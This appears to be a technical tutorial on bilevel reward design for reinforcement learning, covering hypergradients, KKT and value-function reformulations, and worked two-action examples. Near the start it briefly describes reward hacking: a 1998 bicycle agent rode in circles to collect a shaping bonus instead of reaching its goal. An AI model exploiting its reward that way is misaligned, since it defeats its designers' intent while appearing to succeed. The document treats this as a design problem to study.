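# Solving two-level reward design problems: single-level reformulations, hypergradients and the errors of approximate inner solutions

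## Reward design as an optimization problem with a learning agent inside it

Reward design means choosing the numerical signal that a reinforcement-learning agent learns to maximize. The designer usually cares about the agent's behavior rather than the reward itself, for instance whether a robot hand closes a door or whether a program avoids a shortcut that its owner has ruled out. The agent trains on the reward, and the designer then judges the resulting policy.

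A good reward is therefore the solution of one optimization problem that contains another, a structure called bilevel optimization. The designer's problem is the outer one and the agent's is the inner one. The designer's score depends on the solution to the inner problem, which takes a whole training run to find, so in general nobody can write down a formula for the score and minimize it.

### The agent's problem

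Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′|s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. In practice, a vector of parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, determines the policy. The return is the discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory, r(s₀, a₀) + γr(s₁, a₁) + γ²r(s₂, a₂) and so on. The value function V^π(s) is the average return of policy π from state s, and the Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the average return from s when the first action is a and π chooses every later action.

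The designer influences the agent through the reward. Let x be the numbers the designer can set, and r_x the resulting reward. One entry of x might be the amount the designer subtracts from the agent's reward as a penalty for some behavior. Each x gives the agent a different problem, and the optimal-value function V*(x) is the highest return the agent can reach under r_x.

Often r_x is the task's own reward plus a shaping reward, an extra signal that marks progress. The agent trains on the sum, but the designer still judges it on the task reward alone (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*). A shaping reward can teach the wrong behavior. Bahrpeyma gives the example of a bicycle-riding agent from 1998 that rode in circles to collect its progress bonus instead of reaching the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) show in *Policy invariance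 under reward transformations* that the optimal policy stays the same if the shaping reward equals γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state (the potential). No other additive form guarantees this without further assumptions about the task. A designer who restricts x to potentials can therefore speed up training but cannot change what a fully trained agent does.

Most of the theory also changes the agent's objective slightly. It adds a bonus for acting randomly: at every step the agent receives its reward plus τ times the entropy of its policy in that state, where the entropy is −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s) and the weight τ is the temperature. The best policy then has a closed form, which Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025) use in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*:

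π*(a|s) = exp(Q*(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q*(s, a′)/τ),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ and Q* counts future entropy bonuses as well as future rewards. Better actions get more probability, but every action gets some. The attraction for a designer is that the best policy is unique and moves smoothly as the reward moves. The price is that the agent no longer maximizes the plain return, and at a high temperature it goes on choosing bad actions fairly often.

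### The designer's problem

The designer has an objective f(x, θ), which may depend on the reward parameters directly and on the policy. Taking f as a cost, the problem is

minimize f(x, θ) over x, subject to θ being a best response under r_x.

A best response is a policy that solves the inner problem for a given x, and θ*(x) denotes its parameters. Substituting θ*(x) into f gives the hyper-objective F(x) = f(x, θ*(x)), which depends only on x. This notation assumes that each x has only one best response. Entropy regularization ensures this, but without it an x can have several.

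*Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024) formulates both reward shaping and reinforcement learning from human feedback as problems of this form. In reward shaping, f is minus the policy's return on the original task reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of trajectories and a reward model learns from their choices. Here x is the reward model, and f measures how badly it predicts those choices. f also depends on the policy, because the trajectories come from the policy trained on the current reward.

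Economists call this arrangement a leader-follower or Stackelberg problem. Salas (2024), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, traces it to Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 thesis, which modified Cournot's model of two firms selling the same good. In Cournot's model, each firm takes the other's output as given, and they end up with equal profits. Stackelberg let one firm, the leader, predict the other's reaction and account for it in its own decision. In Salas's example with linear prices, this raises the leader's profit by an eighth and cuts the follower's by almost half, compared with Cournot's model. A reward designer is in the leader's position because the designer sets the reward first and the agent treats it as given. A designer who can predict the agent's reaction does better than one who cannot. The follower in reward design may be only a training program, which fits Salas's remark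 that the lower level can simply be the leader's model of how the follower will react.

Searching for rewards by computer predates this notation. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) separated the reward that drives an agent's learning from a fitness function that scores the agent's whole history. They defined the optimal reward as the one that leads the learner to the highest average fitness. In one experiment, an agent lived in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness counted only the time steps on which the agent was not hungry, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions, each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every reward function that beat the best one based only on fitness also penalized thirst, although fitness gave no direct credit for drinking. Performance depended a good deal on the size of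 the penalty and peaked at 0.04. Rewards that made drinking too attractive kept the agent's thirst down without producing high fitness.

Exhaustive search of this kind soon takes too much computation. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) replaced it with a gradient method. The agent used a model of its world to plan a few steps ahead, then picked an action at random, favoring those with higher planned value. Since planning converts a reward into behavior by a known calculation, the reward parameters are in effect policy parameters, and Sorg and colleagues could differentiate the designer's return through the plan. They adjusted the reward while the agent was still acting. Training a neural network is a much longer calculation than planning a few steps ahead, however, and later work has had to deal with that difference.

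Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) wrote out both levels for deep reinforcement learning in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*. They start from an existing shaping reward, which may be good or bad. The agent trains on the true reward plus the shaping reward times a weight that can differ for each state and action. The outer problem is to choose the weights that maximize the true reward the resulting policy earns. They propose three approximations to the gradient for this problem.

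The earliest of these formulations, by Singh and colleagues, scored what a particular learning algorithm achieved in a finite lifetime. The latest, the bilevel form, scores an exact optimum of the inner problem. This makes the mathematics tractable, but real training only approaches that optimum.

### What one trial costs

Most designers still search for reward functions by hand. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92 percent said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. Language models now propose many of the rewards, but the steps are the same. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of such systems by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, describes these steps as proposing a reward, training a policy, evaluating the behavior and revising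 the reward. In one round from the study, a language model wrote eight candidate rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button, and a separate policy was trained on each for a million simulation steps. The best policy succeeded 89 percent of the time and the worst never succeeded. A full search in the study was limited to 40 training runs.

In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) estimate that on harder tasks, such as robotics or power-grid control, evaluating one reward takes hours and a full search takes hundreds of hours. When they ran a tree search over rewards on seven robot-hand tasks, 77 percent of the 684 candidates neither improved on the best reward so far nor entered any later prompt to the language model. *RF-Agent* (2026), which introduced this type of tree search, lists repeated policy training among its limitations. *R²E* (2026) explicitly states the task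 as a bilevel problem, and its outer loop also trains an agent for each reward it evaluates.

Li and colleagues treat F as a black box: they put in a reward, train the agent and read off a score. A designer can still estimate which way to move x by changing one parameter at a time and retraining. With n parameters, a single estimate of the gradient takes at least n + 1 training runs, and random variation between runs makes the differences in score noisy.

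Gradient methods try to get the direction for all n parameters from one trained agent. Adjusting numbers cannot change the structure of a reward program, such as which events it rewards at all, a limit that Li and colleagues point out for a related technique. Someone therefore has to choose the form of r_x first. That still leaves plenty for gradient methods to tune, because according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, most of the generated rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds of the search mainly adjust the coefficients.

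### A two-action example

The following example, constructed for this text, is small enough to solve exactly. There is one state and the agent makes one choice. The intended action A earns it 1. The forbidden action B earns it 2 − x, where x is a reward penalty that the designer sets. Without a penalty, B pays twice as much as A. Let p be the probability that the agent chooses B, so that p plays the part of θ. The designer wants B to be rare, but reward penalties are costly, and the objective to minimize is

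f(x, p) = p + 0.1x².

The agent maximizes its expected reward plus the entropy bonus:

(1 − p) · 1 + p(2 − x) + τ[−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)].

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives 1 − x + τ log((1 − p)/p) = 0. With τ = 1, the best response is

p*(x) = 1/(1 + exp(x − 1)),

and the highest value the agent can reach, entropy bonus included, is V*(x) = log(e + exp(2 − x)). At x = 1 the two actions pay the same and the agent picks each half of the time. Larger penalties push p down gradually. An agent without the entropy bonus would switch from B to A all at once as x passed 1.

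Inserting the best response into f gives the hyper-objective, F(x) = 1/(1 + exp(x − 1)) + 0.1x². Some of its values:

| Reward penalty x | Probability of B, p*(x) | Cost of the penalty, 0.1x² | F(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.731 | 0 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| 1.23 | 0.443 | 0.151 | 0.594 |
| 2 | 0.269 | 0.400 | 0.669 |
| 3 | 0.119 | 0.900 | 1.019 |

F reaches its minimum of about 0.594 at x ≈ 1.23, where p ≈ 0.44. This minimum is unique because the second derivative of F stays above 0.1 everywhere. The agent still takes the forbidden action 44 percent of the time because it responds weakly to the penalty at this temperature, and raising x past 1.23 would add more to F than the reduction in p would subtract.

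### Why the obvious derivative is wrong

Suppose the designer starts at x = 1 and considers raising the penalty. The partial derivative of f with respect to x, with p held fixed, is 0.2x. At x = 1 this is 0.2, so a small increase in the penalty appears to make matters worse. A designer who keeps following this derivative downhill ends at x = 0, where the agent chooses B 73 percent of the time and F is 0.731.

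The calculation leaves out the reason for having a penalty at all. When x changes, the agent retrains and p changes with it, at the rate dp*/dx = −p(1 − p). The total derivative counts both effects:

dF/dx = 0.2x − p(1 − p).

At x = 1 the derivative equals 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05. Its sign has flipped, so the designer should raise the penalty. The derivative reaches zero at x ≈ 1.23, where the marginal cost of a larger penalty offsets the marginal fall in p. The two answers correspond to the two models of competing firms. Treating the agent's behavior as given leads to a Cournot-type equilibrium with a cost of 0.731, while anticipating the agent's reaction lowers the cost to 0.594.

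With many parameters, the total derivative is the hypergradient,

∇F(x) = ∂f/∂x + (dθ*/dx)ᵀ ∂f/∂θ,

with both partial derivatives evaluated at the best response. Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026) make the same split in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, where the leader alters the agent's environment instead of its reward. They call the part that comes from the agent's changed behavior the influence term. In pure reward shaping it is all there is: the return on the original task does not contain x, so the partial derivative is zero for every x and gives no direction whatever.

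The term that is hard to compute is dθ*/dx, the change in each policy parameter per unit change in each reward parameter when the agent is retrained to convergence. For a network with a million weights and a reward with a hundred parameters, it has a hundred million entries, and an ordinary training run computes none of them. Estimating the effect by retraining is sensitive to measurement error even in the small example. Between x = 0.9 and x = 1.1, F falls by only 0.01, so an error of one percentage point in a single measurement of p could hide the slope entirely.

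### Two ways around the inner training run

Reformulation methods remove the learning agent from the problem. They treat θ as another variable that the designer's optimizer adjusts together with x, and they add conditions that hold only when θ is a best response. These may be the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard equations and inequalities for an optimum under constraints, or the requirement that the policy's return equal V*(x). In the latter case the optimizer usually works with an optimality penalty, a term with weight λ that penalizes any shortfall from V*(x). Hypergradient methods keep the agent, train it, and differentiate its response. Some apply the implicit function theorem to the trained policy, some use the equation that the entropy-regularized value function satisfies, and others differentiate through a limited number of learning updates (unrolling). Researchers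 have disagreed about whether the derivative exists. Shen and colleagues chose an optimality penalty partly because the agent's return is not a convex function of its policy, which in their view leaves the implicit gradient undefined. Yang and colleagues showed that convexity is not needed once the agent has an entropy bonus, because the optimal-value function is then the unique solution of a smooth fixed-point equation, which can be differentiated instead. A reformulation can produce a pair (x, θ) in which θ is not quite a best response, so that an agent actually trained on r_x behaves differently from the one the designer planned for. A hypergradient method uses a policy that training did produce, but if training stopped early, the derivative at that policy may lead the designer to change x in the wrong direction.

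## Replacing the agent by its optimality conditions: the KKT reformulation

With the KKT conditions as constraints, a solver can look for the reward and the policy together, without a training run. Write the inner problem as minimizing ℓ(x, y) over y subject to c_j(x, y) ≤ 0 for j = 1, …, m. The conditions attach a multiplier μ_j to each constraint and require

- stationarity: ∇_y ℓ(x, y) + Σ μ_j ∇_y c_j(x, y) = 0,
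- feasibility: c_j(x, y) ≤ 0 and μ_j ≥ 0 for every j,
- complementary slackness: μ_j c_j(x, y) = 0 for every j.

A constraint's multiplier measures how much the inner optimum would improve if the constraint were relaxed slightly. Complementary slackness means that an inequality constraint with slack has a multiplier of zero. Equality constraints have no slackness condition, and their multipliers can have either sign.

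The designer now minimizes f(x, y) over x, y and μ together, subject to these conditions. This single-level problem is called a mathematical program with complementarity constraints. *BilevelJump.jl* (Dias Garcia, Bodin and Street, 2022) automates this reformulation for convex inner problems. The user enters the two problems separately, and the package derives the conditions and passes the combined program to a standard solver.

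### The agent's linear program

An agent's return is not a concave function of its policy, which seems to rule the method out. For a decision process with finitely many states and actions, a change of variables solves this. Let ρ(s) be the probability of starting in state s, and let q(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The agent's problem is then

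maximize Σ q(s, a) r_x(s, a) over q ≥ 0,

subject to Σ_a q(s′, a) = ρ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) q(s, a) for every state s′,

where the last sum runs over all s and a. The constraint is a balance: visits to s′ equal starts in s′ plus discounted arrivals from elsewhere. Dividing q(s, a) by the total for state s gives back the policy. For a fixed x this is a linear program.

Every linear program has a dual, and here the dual has one variable V(s) per state:

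minimize Σ ρ(s) V(s),

subject to V(s) ≥ r_x(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) for every s and a.

These constraints, the Bellman inequalities, require V(s) to be at least the agent's return from taking any action in s and collecting V afterwards. The smallest V that satisfies them is the highest return available from each state, and its average over starting states is V*(x).

The variables V(s) are the multipliers on the balance equations. The multiplier on q(s, a) ≥ 0 is the slack in the corresponding Bellman inequality,

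μ(s, a) = V(s) − r_x(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′),

which is what the agent loses by taking a once in s and acting optimally from then on. Complementary slackness is q(s, a) μ(s, a) = 0. In words, the agent never takes an action that costs it anything.

Reward design becomes the problem of minimizing f(x, q) over x, q and V, subject to the balance equations, the Bellman inequalities and complementary slackness. In reward shaping, f is minus the return on the task reward, so it is linear in q. If r_x is also a weighted sum with weights x, everything in the program is linear except the products q(s, a) μ(s, a). The designer can skip the training run but must know the transition probabilities P, which a reinforcement-learning agent can learn without.

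Strong duality, the fact that a linear program and its dual have the same optimal value, offers another way to write the link. Adding up all the products and using the balance equations gives

Σ q(s, a) μ(s, a) = Σ ρ(s) V(s) − Σ q(s, a) r_x(s, a).

No product is negative, so their sum is zero only if each product is zero. The single equation Σ q r_x = Σ ρV can therefore replace the separate equations that set the product to zero for each state-action pair. Its drawback is that the left side multiplies q by the designer's variables x.

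Using strong duality to rewrite the objective can make the problem much easier to solve. Goyal and Richard (2023), in *Globally Solving a Class of Bilevel Programs with Spatial Price Equilibrium Constraints*, did this for a firm that chooses where to build while a market sets the prices. Solvers for such problems begin by dropping the complementarity constraints, which gives an optimistic bound on the optimal value. This bound was often infinite, and so useless, with the plain KKT version, but it was always finite with the rewritten version, which also solved much faster.

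### Solving the two-action example

Take the example from the previous section and remove the entropy bonus, so that τ = 0. There is one state, with q(B) = p and q(A) = 1 − p, and V is a single number. The slacks are V − 1 for A and V − 2 + x for B, and both must be at least zero. Complementary slackness requires

(1 − p)(V − 1) = 0 and p(V − 2 + x) = 0.

In each equation one factor must be zero, which leaves four cases.

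| Zero factor for A | Zero factor for B | Consequence | Lowest f = p + 0.1x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − p | V − 2 + x | p = 1 and x ≤ 1 | 1, at x = 0 |
| V − 1 | p | p = 0 and x ≥ 1 | 0.1, at x = 1 |
| V − 1 | V − 2 + x | x = 1, any p | 0.1, at p = 0 |
| 1 − p | p | impossible | none |

The program returns x = 1, p = 0 and f = 0.1. With τ = 1, the agent responded only weakly, so the best penalty was 1.23 and f was 0.594. Here the agent switches completely, so a smaller penalty is enough. However, at exactly x = 1 the agent is indifferent, and the program assumes that it chooses A.

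A solver that searches locally will stay at the point in the first row of the table if it starts there. Near x = 0 the agent takes B every time, and a slightly larger penalty adds cost without changing what the agent does. The point x = 0, p = 1 is therefore a true local solution of the designer's problem, with f = 1.

### Integer variables and the bound M

Going through the cases one by one guarantees the global optimum, but m complementarity constraints produce 2^m cases. The standard approach leaves the enumeration to a mixed-integer solver. It gives each state and action a variable z(s, a) that is either 0 or 1, and replaces the product by two linear constraints:

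q(s, a) ≤ M′ z(s, a) and μ(s, a) ≤ M(1 − z(s, a)).

If z is 1, the agent may take the action and the slack must be zero. If z is 0, the slack may be anything up to M and the agent does not take the action. Dias Garcia and colleagues trace this technique, called big-M, to a 1981 paper by Fortuny-Amat and McCarl.

M must be at least as large as any slack that can occur at a best response. Suppose the designer sets M = 0.5 in the two-action example. Deterring B requires p = 0 and V = 1, so the slack of B is x − 1, and the constraint x − 1 ≤ 0.5 rules out every penalty above 1.5. Those penalties are valid, since the agent's best response to each is to choose A, but the solver excludes them without warning.

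Here the answer happens to remain x = 1. But suppose the penalty is already 2 and changing it costs money, so that f = p + 0.1(x − 2)². The best choice is to leave the penalty at 2, which gives f = 0. With M = 0.5, the program returns x = 1.5, which gives f = 0.025, and the solver certifies this solution as globally optimal.

Raising M until the answer stops changing does not guarantee that M is large enough. Salas cites a 2019 counterexample to such incremental rules and a 2020 proof that testing whether a given M is large enough is very hard in general, although a 2023 result shows that valid constants can be computed efficiently. In a decision process, the range of the rewards gives a valid M. If all rewards lie between r_min and r_max for every x the designer may choose, no slack at the optimal values exceeds (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ). With a range of 1 and γ = 0.99, M = 100 is safe. However,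 a large M slows the solver down. The solver lets z take fractional values while searching, and with M = 100 a slack of 1 is compatible with z = 0.99, so the constraint restricts little until the solver has fixed z.

*On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* (2020) gives a mixed-integer program of this kind for a problem closely related to reward design. A principal offers payments in a Markov decision process to lead an agent to a set of target states, without knowing which of several reward functions the agent has. A payment of at most the range of the agent's rewards plus a margin ε is enough to make any chosen action the agent's only optimal one in that state, and M is twice that amount. The program also requires each possible agent to have a unique optimal policy, so the outcome does not depend on how the agent breaks ties. In the two-action example, a margin of 0.05 would raise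 the penalty to 1.05 and the cost to 0.110.

The designer can also avoid M by declaring that at most one of q(s, a) and μ(s, a) may be nonzero (a "special ordered set of type 1"). The solver then branches on which of them is zero. Goyal and Richard chose this method because a badly chosen M can give wrong answers. Salas considers the choice between the two methods open.

Both methods quickly become slow as the problem grows. A ten-by-ten grid with four actions per cell has 400 complementarity constraints, which give about 10^120 cases. Restricting the solver to deterministic policies, which choose one action per cell, still leaves about 10^60. Solvers discard most cases without examining them, but the worst-case time still grows exponentially. Salas proves that linear bilevel problems are NP-hard by showing that the knapsack problem, choosing the best set of items under a weight limit, can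 be written as a linear bilevel problem.

The problem remains hard when the agent faces a Markov decision process. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (2024) proves that choosing a bonus reward under a budget is NP-hard. To make the agent turn left in a given state, the principal must offer a bonus at least as large as the reward the agent loses by turning left. A limited budget will not cover every state, so the principal must choose among them, much as in the knapsack problem. A robot arm with continuous joint angles has no finite list of states to choose from.

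### Convex inner problems

The reformulation relies on a policy that satisfies the KKT conditions being a best response, which is true when the inner problem is convex. The converse, that every best response satisfies the conditions, also needs a constraint qualification, a regularity condition on how the constraints are written. Dempe and Dutta proved that when the inner problem is convex and the constraint qualification holds, the reformulation and the original problem have the same global solutions. Zemkoho and Zhou (2020) restate this theorem in *Theoretical and Numerical Comparison of the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker and Value Function Reformulations*.

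They also repeat an example of how the reformulation can fail without a constraint qualification. The designer minimizes (x − 1)² + y², and the follower minimizes x²y subject to y² ≤ 0. The follower can only choose y = 0, so the solution is x = 1, with objective value 0. The stationarity condition is x² + 2μy = 0, which at y = 0 holds only for x = 0. The reformulation therefore returns x = 0, with objective value 1. This failure cannot occur for the agent's linear program, because linear constraints always satisfy a constraint qualification.

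Local solutions are less reliable when the multipliers are not unique, even if the inner problems are convex. *KKT Reformulations for Single Leader and Multi-Follower Games* (Chaipunya, Thirumulanathan and Dutta, 2025) gives a small example. A leader picks u, and two identical followers each pick the largest y that satisfies y ≤ 1 − u and y ≤ 1 + u. To keep all three numbers close to 1, the leader minimizes (u − 1)² + 2(y − 1)². The followers respond with y = 1 − |u|, so the only local or global solution is u = 1/3 and y = 2/3, where the leader's objective is 2/3.

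The reformulation has a second local solution at u = 0, y = 1, with an objective value of 1. Both constraints bind there, and their multipliers can be any nonnegative pair that sums to 1. Suppose the solver has set the multiplier on y ≤ 1 + u to 1 and the other to 0. As long as the first multiplier stays positive, complementary slackness forces y = 1 + u, and the other constraint then allows only u ≤ 0. Moving in that direction raises the objective, so the solver stops. With the two multiplier values swapped, it would have moved on to u = 1/3. A local solution of the reformulation is guaranteed to be a local solution of the original problem only if it is locally optimal for every possible choice of multipliers, a condition that Chaipunya and colleagues call hard to verify in practice.

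This problem does not arise in the agent's linear program if every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. The dual then has only one solution for each x, and that solution changes continuously with x. Each pair (x, q) therefore corresponds to exactly one point of the reformulation, and the local solutions match. Without this assumption, V can be too high in a state that the agent never reaches, and the multipliers are no longer unique.

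Complementarity constraints also cause numerical trouble. Most solvers for smooth problems rely on the Mangasarian–Fromovitz constraint qualification, which requires the gradients of the equality constraints to be linearly independent and a direction to exist that satisfies the equalities to first order while moving strictly inside every binding inequality. Ye (2019) notes in *Constraint qualifications and optimality conditions in bilevel optimization* that a program with complementarity constraints violates this qualification at every feasible point. For example, suppose a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 and ab = 0. At a point with a = 0 and b > 0, moving strictly inside a ≥ 0 means increasing a, which makes ab positive to first order and so violates the equality. At a = b = 0, the gradient of ab is zero, so the equality gradients cannot be linearly independent.

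The strong-duality equation has the same defect, because feasible q and V can never make the duality gap negative, so no direction leads strictly inside the constraint "gap at most zero". A related method replaces the KKT conditions with the Wolfe dual. Li, Lin and colleagues (2022) report in *A novel approach for bilevel programs based on Wolfe duality* that this method can satisfy the qualification in some problems. For the agent's linear program, though, it reduces to the strong-duality equation, so it has the same defect.

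The usual remedy is to allow a small violation of complementarity and reduce it in stages. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) automates this for convex inner problems. Its Python package derives the KKT conditions, relaxes complementarity, and solves a series of smooth problems, reducing the allowed violation each time.

In the two-action example, suppose the sum of the two products may be as large as 0.1 instead of zero, so that the agent may fall short of its best return by 0.1. The relaxed program then has the solution x = 0.9 and p = 0, with f = 0.081, which is lower than the true optimum of 0.1. But at x = 0.9, B still gives a higher return than A, so a fully trained agent always takes B, and f rises to 1.081. Reducing the allowed shortfall to ε moves the penalty to 1 − ε, but the agent still always takes B at any penalty below 1. The designer therefore has to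 add a margin to the computed penalty before using it.

Zemkoho and Zhou compared the KKT version with the version that requires the inner objective to reach its optimal value, using a similar Newton-type method on each. Neither was clearly better in theory, but on a library of test problems the optimal-value version generally needed fewer iterations and less time and gave more accurate answers. The KKT version contains first derivatives of the inner objective, so Newton's method also needs its third derivatives.

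### Mirrlees's example

Without convexity, the KKT conditions also hold at points that are not best responses. One might hope that the extra points do little harm, because the true solution is still among the candidates. The economist James Mirrlees constructed an example in which the true solution is not even a stationary point of the reformulated problem. The designer minimizes

(x − 2)² + (y − 1)²,

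and the agent chooses y to minimize

−x exp(−(y + 1)²) − exp(−(y − 1)²).

The agent's cost has two valleys, one near y = −1 with a depth of about x and one near y = 1 with a depth of about 1. The designer wants x = 2 and y = 1, but once x exceeds 1, the valley near y = −1 is deeper, so the agent chooses y near −1.

There are no constraints on y, so the KKT conditions reduce to a zero derivative:

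2x(y + 1) exp(−(y + 1)²) + 2(y − 1) exp(−(y − 1)²) = 0.

Solving for x gives a curve,

x = ((1 − y)/(1 + y)) · exp(4y).

The reformulation's solution is the point on this curve closest to (2, 1), which is about (1.99, 0.895). But the agent's best response to x = 1.99 is a different local minimum of its cost, at y ≈ −0.98. Checking the second derivative would not reveal the mistake, because y = 0.895 is also a local minimum.

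To find the true solution, the designer has to compare the agent's cost at its local minima. For x above 1, the agent's y is close to −1, and the designer's cost is more than 3.8. For x up to 1, y is close to 1, and the designer's cost is lowest at x = 1. There the agent's cost is the same for y and −y, so its two minima, at y ≈ ±0.9575, are tied. If the agent picks the positive one, the designer's cost is 1.002.

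| | x | y | Designer's cost | Agent's payoff (minus its cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution of the reformulation | 1.99 | 0.895 | 0.011 | 1.04 |
| Agent's best response to that x | 1.99 | −0.980 | 3.92 | 2.01 |
| True solution | 1 | 0.9575 | 1.002 | 1.02 |

The designer's cost is 0.011 at the reformulation's solution, but 3.92 when the agent responds optimally. A local solver started at the true solution, (1, 0.9575), would also move away from it, because the curve continues smoothly toward larger x and the designer's cost falls steadily along it. The true solution is optimal only because the agent would switch valleys beyond x = 1, and a zero derivative gives no information about the other valley. Adding the constraint that the agent's cost equal its optimal value would exclude the false solution.

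Mirrlees was writing about moral hazard, in which an employer cannot observe how hard an employee works and must pay according to results. The pay schedule corresponds to the reward function, and effort corresponds to the policy. Economists had been replacing the employee's choice of effort with the condition that the derivative of the employee's expected utility with respect to effort be zero, which they call the first-order approach. The best-known conditions that justify this are that better results are stronger evidence of high effort (the monotone likelihood ratio property) and that the probability of falling below any given result declines with effort at a diminishing rate (convexity of the distribution function). Together they make optimal pay rise with results and make that utility concave in effort, so a zero derivative identifies the best choice.

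The linear program over visit frequencies does the same for a finite decision process, without assuming anything about the rewards. Neither remedy applies when θ is the weights of a neural network, because the visit frequencies are then a complicated nonlinear function of θ.

### Policies with almost no gradient

Softmax policies, which turn a score for each action into a probability, have a further weakness. They can be far from optimal and still have a gradient close to zero. With one score θ(s, a) for each state and action, the derivative of the return with respect to that score is

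q(s, a) [Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)].

The bracket is the advantage of action a, the amount by which its value exceeds the policy's average. The factor in front is how often the agent takes that action. An excellent action that the agent almost never takes therefore contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

The formula resembles complementary slackness, since both multiply a frequency by a gap, but the softmax condition lacks the linear program's Bellman inequalities, which prevent any action from doing better than V. Every deterministic policy, good or bad, makes all the products zero, and a softmax policy can come arbitrarily close to a deterministic one when its scores are large.

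In the two-action example with τ = 0, let θ be the score of B minus the score of A, so that p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). The agent's return is 1 + p(1 − x), and its derivative with respect to θ is (1 − x)p(1 − p). For finite θ this is exactly zero only at x = 1, but numerical solvers treat a derivative within a small tolerance, say 0.0001, as zero. At x = 0 and θ = −10, p and the derivative are both about 0.000045, so the solver accepts the point. The agent's return there is about 1 when it could be 2, which is nearly the largest shortfall possible.

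The designer's optimizer will tend toward such points because they make f small. With no penalty and an agent that appears to avoid B anyway, f is about 0.00005, far below the true optimum of 0.1. Without a penalty, a fully trained agent would take B every time, raising f to 1. Ordinary training can also stall at such points. Starting from θ = −10, gradient ascent with a step size of 1 takes about 22,000 steps to raise p appreciably, and until then the run appears to have converged.

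An entropy bonus only partly helps. With τ = 1 the derivative becomes (1 − x − θ)p(1 − p), which is zero at only one finite θ, the best response. But at x = 0 and θ = −10 the derivative is only 0.0005, even though the policy is far from the best response, p = 0.731. Differentiating with respect to p instead of θ removes the factor p(1 − p) and gives 11, which is too large for a solver to accept as zero.

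A more direct test is to check the Bellman inequalities, by computing whether Q^π(s, a) exceeds V^π(s) for any action in any state. If it never does so by more than ε, the policy's return is within ε/(1 − γ) of the best possible. At x = 0 and θ = −10 with τ = 0, Q^π for action B exceeds V^π by almost 1, so the policy fails the test. The check takes little compute in a small decision process. For a large network, it depends on accurate estimates of Q^π for actions that the policy hardly ever takes, and the agent's own experience contains very little data about those actions.

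## Penalizing the agent's distance from its best return: the value-function reformulation

In Mirrlees's example, the false solution satisfied every derivative condition but gave the agent a payoff of 1.04 when 2.01 was available. The second reformulation compares payoffs directly. Write π for the policy itself instead of its parameters, and let V(x, π) be its return under r_x, averaged over starting states and including any entropy bonus. The designer's problem becomes

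minimize f(x, π) over x and π, subject to V*(x) − V(x, π) ≤ 0.

No policy can earn more than V*(x), so the left side (the gap) is never negative, and it is zero exactly when π is a best response. This argument uses no derivatives, and the return need not be concave in the policy. It follows that if the agent has a best response to every x, this problem and the original bilevel problem have the same local and global solutions, as Zemkoho and Zhou state in a theorem.

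They also repeat an example in which the KKT version has no solution. The leader minimizes x subject to x ≥ 0, and the follower minimizes y₁ subject to y₁² − x ≤ y₂ ≤ −y₁². At x = 0 the follower's only option is y = (0, 0), so the solution is x = 0. But no multipliers satisfy the KKT conditions there, because the derivatives of both constraints with respect to y₁ are zero while that of the objective is 1. The KKT program allows values of x arbitrarily close to 0, but not 0 itself. The value-function version has the correct solution, x = 0.

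For a finite decision process without an entropy bonus, this constraint is the strong-duality equation, except that finding V*(x) now requires solving the agent's problem for each x. A reinforcement-learning algorithm can do this from experience, so the method also works when the transition probabilities are unknown, but it still requires training.

V* can also have kinks. In the two-action example with τ = 0, V*(x) is the larger of 1 and 2 − x, which has a kink at x = 1, where the solution lies. An entropy bonus removes this kink. Zemkoho and Zhou point out that the standard conditions for a smooth V* are much stronger than those that make the KKT version smooth.

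### Why no finite multiplier works

At an ordinary constrained optimum, the gradient of the objective and a multiple of the constraint's gradient cancel. That can fail here because, as with the strong-duality equation, no policy lies strictly inside the constraint. With an entropy bonus, the gap is smooth and reaches its minimum at every point that satisfies the constraint, so its gradient there is zero and no multiple of it can cancel a nonzero gradient of f.

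In the example, ∂f/∂p is 1 everywhere, whereas the gap near the best response is about (p − p*)²/(2p*(1 − p*)). Moving p slightly below p* lowers f in proportion to the move, but the agent's lost return grows only with its square. Whatever finite price the designer puts on lost return, a small enough deviation is worth it. The usual approach is therefore to charge a price λ and make it large:

minimize f(x, π) + λ[V*(x) − V(x, π)].

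The second term is the optimality penalty. Without the entropy bonus, a moderate λ can be enough to recover the exact solution. In the example, when p = 0 and x is below 1, the gap is 1 − x, which is proportional to the distance from the solution, and any λ above 0.2 gives exactly x = 1 and p = 0.

### A gradient without second derivatives

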